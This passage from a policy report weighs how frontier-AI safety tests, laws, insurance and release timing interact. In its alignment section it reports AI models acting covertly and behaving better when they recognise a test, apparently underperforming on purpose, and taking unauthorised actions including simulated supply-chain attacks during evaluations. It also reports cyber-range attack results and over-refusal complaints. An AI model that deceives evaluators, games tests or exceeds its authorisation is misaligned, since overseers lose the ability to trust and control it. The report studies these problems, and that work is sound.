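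Because the first score depends on what else is available, the same behaviour can be rated critical one year and harmless a few years later. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that alarmed security teams worldwide in December 2021. Helping someone find it before anyone else knew about it would have been dangerous. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same help rates zero. This is sensible for a single jailbreak, but it also means that if one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models become less serious on this scale.

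The Amazon finding would also rate zero on Anthropic's account, since weaker models could do the same thing. One party to the dispute therefore wrote a scale that would have decided it in that party's favor, though this does not make the scale wrong.

CNAS independently proposed a similar list of questions: how widely a jailbreak works, whether it holds up over long tasks, how dangerous the resulting information is, and how many people could use it. The main difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the rating, by reproducing each jailbreak and trying it on other companies' models. The two proposals suggest that people roughly agree on what to measure. Neither gives a score above which a model must come off the market, which was the decision in dispute in June.

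The industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing in September could open by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could make companies' safeguards easier to compare, but could not by itself prevent another Fable 5 dispute, because the government would not have agreed to its pass mark.

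### Europe postpones its own law

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by how they are used. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and companies that sell AI for them have to manage its risks, test its accuracy and let people oversee it. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Act describes them in general terms and leaves the detail to European standards committees. In 2023 the European Commission asked for those standards by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline.

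EU legislators responded by postponing the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the original duties would have started.

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
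| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the new dates. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the extra time lets the committee publish standards showing companies how to comply. The Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, would have started the duties some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. The adopted regulation uses only the fixed dates. If the standards are late again, the duties will apply without them unless legislators agree to another delay.

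In this case, a missing standard delayed the law while the products stayed on sale. A company can sell recruitment software in Europe until 2 December 2027 without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, although data-protection and discrimination law still apply. Some products may avoid the duties for longer, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to qualify for this exemption, so it could encourage them to launch early.

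Late standards were only one motive for the regulation, which belongs to a wider package meant to simplify EU rules and also eases requirements for some categories of business. Companies had lobbied for relief, and a missing standard is a convenient argument for anyone who wants a rule removed. But the missing standards were also a real problem, especially for small companies, which would have had to pay lawyers to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant.

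In 1962 the US Congress required proof that drugs worked, and the rule applied even though the FDA took more than seven years to define that proof. The burden of that uncertainty fell on drug companies, whereas in the EU it falls on the people the high-risk duties were meant to protect. A missing standard can therefore slow or speed products depending on what the legislature does in the meantime.

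Frontier models fall under a different part of the AI Act, whose duties took effect in August 2025. The postponement mainly affects companies that build high-risk products with those models.

### Who must prove what in American law

American states have mostly told developers to publish their own standards and follow them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does this and also requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires similar frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated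 amendments that brought the law closer to California's. A ban on unreasonable risk, with no way to measure it, could have caused the same trouble that the phrase caused the EPA when it tried to ban asbestos.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check whether a company followed its own framework, but without common thresholds they will find it much harder to judge whether the framework is adequate.

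The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. Under an accord signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Internal controls are also a narrower subject than model safety, since a company could have excellent procedures for approving releases and still lack a reliable test for deception.

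| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What must happen | Who chooses the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer publishes and follows a framework | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Developer publishes and follows a framework | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in 2027, audits in 2028 | Outside auditor checks the developer each year | Mainly the developer |
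| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies hire outside auditors | Developer, with minimum standards for internal controls to come |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Government approves advanced models before release | A new federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies | A new federal regulator |

Two proposals in Congress, neither of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval compulsory, so a missing test could directly delay a release. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A formal standard often takes 18 to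 36 months, so the regulator could have its powers before it has agreed tests.

Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), starts with the metric. It says AI has "no common measuring stick" and would have federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require certain safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The agencies would have six months to publish the scale. That might be enough time for cyberattacks, where tests are fairly advanced, but it is very little for loss of control, where researchers have no settled way to measure the danger.

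### Insurers

An insurer needs some idea of how often a product will cause harm and how much each claim will cost. Generative AI has a short record of claims and few accepted tests that could make up for it, so some insurers have chosen not to cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses excluding generative AI from general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures somebody, damages property or publishes something defamatory. The broadest clause removes all cover for claims arising from generative AI, and a narrower one removes only the cover for defamation and similar harms.

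AI exclusion clauses are optional, so their existence does not show how many businesses have lost cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with these exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point.

A good test would solve only part of the insurers' problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the businesses' mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $25 million. But if all the businesses use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that affects them all at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. Measuring that 1% perfectly would not make the loss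 easier to absorb.

Insurers cover AI when they can measure the risk and limit their share of it. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered policies since 2018 that pay out if an AI system performs worse than its maker promised. This works for a system that detects fraud, for example, because the maker and the insurer can agree on an error rate and check it against past cases. AI agents are harder to insure because they can take many actions and fail in ways that nobody listed in advance.

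The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, is trying to make AI agents insurable by certifying them. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, privacy and accountability. An outside auditor checks the company's controls, testers attack the agent repeatedly, and insurers can then cover companies that hold the certificate. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced insurance for its voice agents based on this certification.

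This certification is close to an agreed safety metric, because the developer and the insurer both accept the result and the insurer loses money if the test is too easy. But the start-up earns money from certificates, which gives it a reason to set a test that developers can pass. A certificate for a customer-service agent is also weak evidence about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

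Insurance exclusions probably slow adoption less than a ban would, because a business can still use the AI and carry the risk itself, perhaps without noticing that its policy has changed. One uninsured mistake could ruin a hospital or a small law firm, so certification might matter more to them than to a large company that can pay its own claims. This fits the hidden-quality model, in which certification helps careful sellers most where buyers have the most to lose.

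### What buyers report and what they buy

Business surveys give limited support to the idea that missing safety tests hold back adoption. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a sample of about 1.2 million firms. For the first two years that it tracked AI, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Bonney and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers up to early 2024 in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*. Firms with no plans to use AI mostly said that it did not apply to their business, and an agreed safety test would not change that.

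Late in 2025 the bureau began asking firms whether they used AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The share reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 17%, mostly because of the new wording.

Firms that already use AI do report worries closer to safety. For its *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Deloitte surveyed 2,773 business leaders in 14 countries in the second half of 2024, all at organisations already trying the technology. When asked what had most held them back in developing and deploying it, they most often chose complying with regulations, at 38%, up from 28% at the beginning of the year. A standard might help if the problem is that the rules are unclear, but not if it is that they are strict.

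Purchases rose through the same period. McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025) surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries that summer, and 88% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. About half of those from organisations using AI had seen it do some harm, most often through inaccurate output. The sample leans towards large companies and people interested in AI, so it can't be compared with the Census figure. But the survey shows that many buyers kept using AI after running into the problem they had worried about.

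Companies' caution is more visible in how much they let AI do. In the same survey, no more than 10% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI agents in any given function. This is roughly what we would expect if, as Amodei claims, companies keep opaque models away from high-stakes work. But agents were also new, expensive to connect to old software, and much less capable in mid-2025 than they are now. None of these surveys included a question about whether an agreed safety test would have changed the decision, so their results can't be used to separate these causes.

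Companies in regulated industries are still buying AI. Alongside its announcements about Fable 5, Anthropic publicised deals with two large technology contractors, TCS and DXC, to bring Claude to banks, airlines and other regulated businesses. A seller's announcement isn't enough to tell whether a bank will let the model approve loans or only summarise documents. But it suggests that the lack of an agreed test affects which tasks a bank gives to AI more than whether it buys AI.

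Buyers can also push developers towards weaker safeguards. Many Fable 5 users complained that it refused too many reasonable requests, and the patch that ended the government's suspension made this worse. In December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis began scoring models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Its index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines five evaluations and is meant to help customers choose between models. However, it has no pass mark, and a bank worried about wrong answers on mortgage applications would need a different test.

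## What can be measured about frontier AI today

Researchers can now compare how well frontier models hack and roughly estimate how much the models help people plan work in biology. They can't yet tell how likely a model is to deceive people or exceed its instructions outside a test. Researchers can also measure a risk well without knowing which score makes a model too dangerous to release, and the few numerical cutoffs that companies and researchers have proposed are based on little evidence.

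### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can hack by testing them on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that experts build with weaknesses to exploit. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of steps without human help. The best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps.

OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 1.7 of those steps in 2024, though it was allowed a tenth of the compute that later models had. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026. A paper describing the range appeared in March, and AISI reported that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it.

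| Test network | What it imitates | First model to finish | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview, by July 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reported December 2026 | Every completed run |

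The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That article reports three successes for GPT-5.5 on the same range, while Anterola and colleagues report two.

AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, remained unsolved about eight months longer than The Last Ones. AISI's December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, describes both models doing original security research to get in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved the range. A setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards.

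None of these networks had anyone defending them, and AISI's ranges have had no penalties for setting off alarms. Success on a range is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack, but weaker evidence that it would get past an alert security team.

The result also depends on how long the model may keep trying. On The Last Ones, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If a pass mark doesn't specify this limit, a company can easily meet it by stopping the test early.

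Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer would have to add safeguards once a model had finished the attack in The Last Ones even once within 100 million tokens. They want to base the decision on a statistical lower bound so that it doesn't depend on one lucky run. But the bound they chose rises above zero after a single success in ten runs, so one success is still enough. That seems reasonable, since a model that has finished the attack once is able to do it. The proposal's weakness is that ten failures would not rule out the ability.

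Private evaluators have harder tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, at least about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at each level. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenge, so the test can still measure improvement. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the evaluators' ratings don't reliably predict how difficult a challenge will be for a model.

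The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. Developers therefore can't avoid it by leaving hacking out of the training, and any sufficiently capable new model needs to be tested for it.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test for a dangerous ability is reassuring only when the model fails it. If a model can't break into a simple network, it probably can't break into a well-defended one. If it breaks into the simple network every time, testers learn only that its ability is at least that high, so they can't tell whether the model is slightly dangerous or very dangerous.

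Ordinary benchmarks go through the same cycle. The newsletter Understanding AI traces it for MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020 on which GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and, in 2025, GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Outgrowing a test is more serious when it measures dangerous capabilities, because the developer loses its evidence for leaving safeguards off.

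Hacking tests may become too easy for AI models before a standards committee can agree on them. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A formal standard often takes 18 to 36 months, and if the faster pace continued for that long, models could complete tasks 14 to 200 times as long.

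GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both crossed the pass mark in April 2026, three months before Anterola and colleagues proposed it. The mark can still serve as a rule for when safeguards must be in place, but it can't show which of the leading models needs stronger ones. The researchers therefore suggest a series of increasingly difficult tests, with separate levels for finding flaws and for breaking into hardened targets.

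### Biological weapons

Researchers use human uplift trials to measure how much an AI model helps people plan a biological attack, because they can't have a model attempt one in a simulated city and count the successes. They give one group internet access and another group internet access plus an AI model, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. If the first group's plans score 30 out of 100 on average and the second group's score 57, the uplift is 57/30, or 1.9.

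In a 2024 RAND trial, people who planned a biological attack with a language model's help produced plans no more workable than those of people who had only the internet. Models helped more in Anthropic's later trials. Anterola and colleagues record an uplift of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, the latter just below the 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. Claude Opus 4.6 helped slightly less than Opus 4.5.

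These differences may be noise. Anthropic's figures came from small samples, and it published no margin of error. With ten people in each group and scores that typically vary by 15 points, the uplift of 1.9 in the example could plausibly be anything from about 1.3 to 2.7. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that the trial was a test and given less help than it could.

Most trials score written plans, but someone with a good plan may still fail to carry out the experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site had 153 beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the results were compatible with AI help being anything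 from a small handicap to a large benefit. The models dated from mid-2025, so newer ones might help more.

Anterola and colleagues tried to find a numerical limit for biological misuse but concluded that there was too little evidence. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. For example, if an untrained person has a 50% chance of getting the plan right, a 5% chance of managing the laboratory work and a 10% chance of completing all the other stages combined, the overall chance is 0.25%. An AI model that made the plan perfect would double that chance, while one that raised the laboratory stage to 50% would multiply it by ten.

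Existing tests mostly measure the planning stage, where models already score near the maximum. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. No externally validated test covers the whole chain from planning through the physical stages. The researchers think the physical stages still hold most people back, but that laboratory automation and protein-design tools are making those stages easier.

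The lack of historical data matters as much as the lack of tests. Analysts can check estimates of ransomware attacks against real incidents, but successful modern biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate of how often AI would make them succeed. Anterola and colleagues suggest asking panels of experts for estimates at each stage and setting a limit when enough of the resulting scenarios exceed a chosen uplift, such as 2.0. This would produce a number that people could agree on, but their agreement would not show that it was right.

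### From ability to expected harm

For hacking, Anterola and colleagues go further and try to turn a test score into an amount of damage:

extra harm = extra attempts × chance of success × harm per success × exposure factor

Take ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and suppose that a model as good as Mythos Preview would add another 5,000. If 60% of these succeed and each costs $4 million, the extra harm is 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The exposure factor then adjusts for how the company releases the model:

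| Type of release | Exposure factor | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $24 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $12 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $108 million |

The researchers acknowledge that most of these inputs are their own guesses. They chose the exposure factors, the number of extra attempts, and how to divide $500 billion in global cybercrime losses among ten kinds of attack. The $500 billion total comes from an outside study, which gives a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

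The 60% is Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones, where nobody was defending the network. When the researchers instead multiply estimates for the separate stages of an attack, they get 8.4%. Using this lower rate would cut the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

Across all ten kinds of attack, public access would add an estimated $67.9 billion in damage a year. The researchers compare this yearly total with the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, although the law's threshold applies to a single incident. By the same method, a model that failed The Last Ones every time would still add $49.9 billion, mostly through phishing and other simple fraud. Using $1 billion as the limit would therefore have ruled out public access to models well before Mythos Preview. The calculation also leaves out the attacks that AI helps defenders stop.

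The formula is more useful for identifying disagreements. A company that wants to sell a hacking model to vetted customers has to argue that its checks keep out nearly all attackers. By the researchers' figures, the checks would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under a public release. An auditor could test the checks by trying to open accounts under false identities.

### Alignment and models that recognise a test

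Alignment tests also have the problem that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Testers may have no way to observe how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered this reasoning to make the model more aware of being tested, and more common when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement was therefore probably due to the model recognising the tests.

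Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can prevent an outside evaluator from reaching a conclusion. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released the model in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card (the document a company publishes about a model's testing), Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought the results meant little without much more work. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model anyway, whereas a hospital device whose main trial had ended this way would have stayed off the market.

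Newer system cards still leave doubt about whether better test results mean better behavior. In simulated workplace tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra. It also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, according to passages of the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). The model may be better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both.

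Different tests can also lead to opposite conclusions. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the security systems around it. Later in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Both results can be true because the tests covered different situations, but a company that could choose between the tests could pick the one whose result it preferred.

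One way round the problem is to study how training produces bad behaviour instead of waiting to catch it in a test. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer could use such measurements to identify what to fix, but they are still far from providing a threshold for release.

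### Pass marks with numbers

Elon Musk's company xAI is unusual in having published numerical limits. Its August 2025 risk framework allows it to deploy a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. The model must also give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, which records a model's normal answer to a question, then pressures it to say something else and checks whether it contradicts itself.

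The limit on restricted queries is less strict than it sounds, because attackers can try more than once. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 14 of them would have roughly even odds of getting an answer. Attackers can also use jailbreaks, as FAR.AI did cheaply against xAI's Grok 4.5.

The limit on dishonesty drew harsher criticism. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety policies, argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that MASK has very little to do with whether a model might cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. xAI also did not explain why it set the limit at 50%. Its model card for Grok 4.1, released that November, reported a dishonesty rate of 49% in the model's reasoning mode, which was up from 43% for Grok 4 but still within the limit.

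xAI's approach has some merit because outsiders could see the number, check it and object to it, which is harder when a threshold is defined in words. Anthropic's policy refers to models that could "significantly help" people make biological weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that on a literal reading "many models already" give significant help to people working on new weapons. It said this reading missed the risk it cared about and that it would probably revise the wording. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is also imprecise. It requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" but doesn't specify how many.

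### A shared measure of capability

Anterola and colleagues think companies could already agree on a numerical limit for one danger, the automation of AI research. OpenAI's framework refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's refers to twice the normal rate for a year. If "several months" means three, both add a year's worth of extra progress, since three months at five times the rate produces fifteen months' worth, twelve more than usual. The researchers propose OpenAI's version as the common limit.

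Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's composite index of benchmarks, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16 points a year, so the model did not reach the limit. The researchers note that companies could cheat by releasing late, which spreads the same gain over more days and lowers the rate. Such a metric could delay a release without making the model any safer.

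OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure, perplexity, on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

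Pachocki published figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on some of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Outsiders could not have learned this from OpenAI's product announcements. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures also give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In some economic models, this kind of information can intensify a race.

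On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the idea of shared measures but noting that this one covers only pretraining and so misses any gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Anthropic's figures. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first.

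Kaplan also warned that a company could make its perplexity look worse without weakening its model. A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies held at a limit could also spend the time finding better training methods.

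Anthropic has an interest here because it competes with OpenAI, and a limit on pretraining might suit one company better than the other. But independent evidence supports the main objection. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

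Comparing companies would be difficult too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score depends on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models can have the worse score, because the measure rewards confidence as well as accuracy. These problems matter less for tracking one company's models over time, which Mowshowitz considers the most useful first step.

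Perplexity measures a model's capability, not its safety. Two models could predict text equally well while one followed its instructions and the other deceived its users. Under OpenAI's proposal, perplexity would determine when a company has to stop and show that it can monitor its models, but there is no agreed test of monitoring. Kaplan suggested tracking how well models evade monitoring, how capable they are after all their training, and how much they speed up AI research.

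### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually had only a short time before release to test a nearly finished model. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for longer and can see much more, such as records of how employees use a model and what went wrong during training. Anthropic has given several outside groups this kind of access, and by December 2026 Apollo had announced a pilot with OpenAI.

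Embedded access reduces the problem of evaluation awareness, because a model doing real work is less likely to behave as if it is being tested. It could also expose weak metrics sooner. For instance, an embedded evaluator might have reported the failures that OpenAI's employees found in its long-task model before the company disclosed them. But the company still decides what evaluators may see and publish. Parts of METR's report on Anthropic, for example, remain redacted.

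Laura Weidinger, Deborah Raji and their colleagues looked to aviation, medicine and cars for lessons about how safety testing matures. They argue that metrics have to reflect performance in real use, that people have to keep revising them, and that the work needs lasting institutions. AI is harder to test than the products of those older fields. An AI model can behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a car's crash resistance does not change in a crash test. Researchers can also collect evidence about a car design for the years it stays on the road, but frontier models replace each other every few months.

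AISI is the closest thing AI has to such an institution. It has its own staff, secure computers and a series of tests that it repeats on each new model. It has had to improve its security after a model took unauthorised actions during one of its hacking tests. AISI cannot block a release, and it does not set a score that models must stay below.

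## How better tests could change release dates

If, by 2029, a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute had a pass mark for safety tests and the power to block releases, release dates would change. Older technologies give a rough idea of how. In the table below, evidence is "strong" if it compares similar products with and without the metric, and "weak" if it relies mostly on the order of events.

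| Case | Who had to prove what | Years from first use to an agreed metric | Effect on deployment | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs after 1962 | Maker, that the drug works | About 8, counted from the new rule | Fewer and later drugs | Moderate for the rule, weak for its missing definition |
| HIV drugs | Maker, that patients benefit | About 5 | Little delay | Moderate |
| Antibiotics for skin infections | Maker, that the drug is not much worse than an old one | 12 without a settled margin | Some drugs years late | Moderate |
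| Alzheimer's drugs | Maker, that patients benefit | Still disputed | One drug approved years early on a disputed measure | Moderate |
| New types of high-risk device | Maker, that the device is safe and effective | About 5 for drug-eluting stents | Pioneers' reviews 7 months longer | Strong for the delay, moderate for its cause |
| IDx-DR | Maker, that the AI diagnoses accurately | About 4 | US launch five years after Europe's | Moderate |
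| Level 3 cars in Germany | Maker, that the car meets a UN regulation | 0, because the test came first | On sale before the US | Weak |
| Driverless taxis in the US | Company, mostly to its own satisfaction | None after 6 | Spread as cost and technology allowed | Moderate |
| Existing chemicals | Government, that the risk is unreasonable | No general metric after 50 | Stayed on sale | Strong |
| Metal-on-metal hips | Maker, that the hip resembles older ones | 0, but the metric took years to measure | Fast spread, then a sudden stop | Moderate |
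| Nuclear reactors | Builder, that the design is cautious | About 29, and then only a goal | Higher costs, little effect on orders | Weak |
| Mobile phones | Nobody, at first | 13 | No visible slowdown | Moderate |

Six of these cases are medical products that needed FDA approval. Four of them probably waited longer because the measure was missing or disputed, while HIV drugs and the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab did not. Four out of six is a weak base rate, because even if the six were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 96%.

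The six cases are not a random sample, because researchers favour products that caused trouble or left good records, and all six come from one agency. Classifying the cases also takes judgement. For example, reactors needed a licence, but the regulator granted licences without a numerical standard.

The table is slightly more useful for estimating how long it takes to agree on a metric. If we leave out driverless taxis and the new Alzheimer's drugs, which have been in use for less than seven years, five of the remaining ten cases had a metric within seven years. Seven years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be late 2029. But AI needs several metrics, and there isn't even a settled method for measuring loss of control.

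### Testing time and release intervals

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview 61 days later and Claude Fable 5 63 days after that. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first partners on 26 June, then released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, at intervals of about ten weeks.

Outside evaluators often need longer than that. For GPT-5 in 2025, METR got access only four weeks before release. In 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

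More time might not have narrowed that range much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers can't try to settle the question themselves.

Results can also arrive too late to affect a release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered models that existed on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might have crossed an early-warning threshold. METR did not spend all 16 weeks testing, since Anthropic's report came out only in August. Still, a warning is much less useful after 16 weeks, because the company may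 already have a newer model.

Suppose a thorough assessment takes 16 weeks and a company finishes a new model every 9 weeks. If the company delayed each release until the assessment was complete and had enough testers to assess two models at once, it could still release a model every 9 weeks, but each one would come out 7 weeks after its successor was finished. If it could assess only one model at a time, it could assess every other model and release one every 18 weeks.

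A shorter test would avoid the delay but miss more faults. If a serious fault appears on average once every 8 weeks of testing, a 16-week test would miss it 14% of the time. A 9-week test would miss it 32% of the time, and a 4-week test 61%.

The company could also rely on results from an earlier model. This is risky when models improve in jumps, as they did in spring 2026. METR (2026) published a risk review of Opus 4.6 on 8 May, a month after Mythos Preview appeared, and the review did not apply to the newer model. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a capability gain as large as the one between these two models had previously taken Anthropic about six months.

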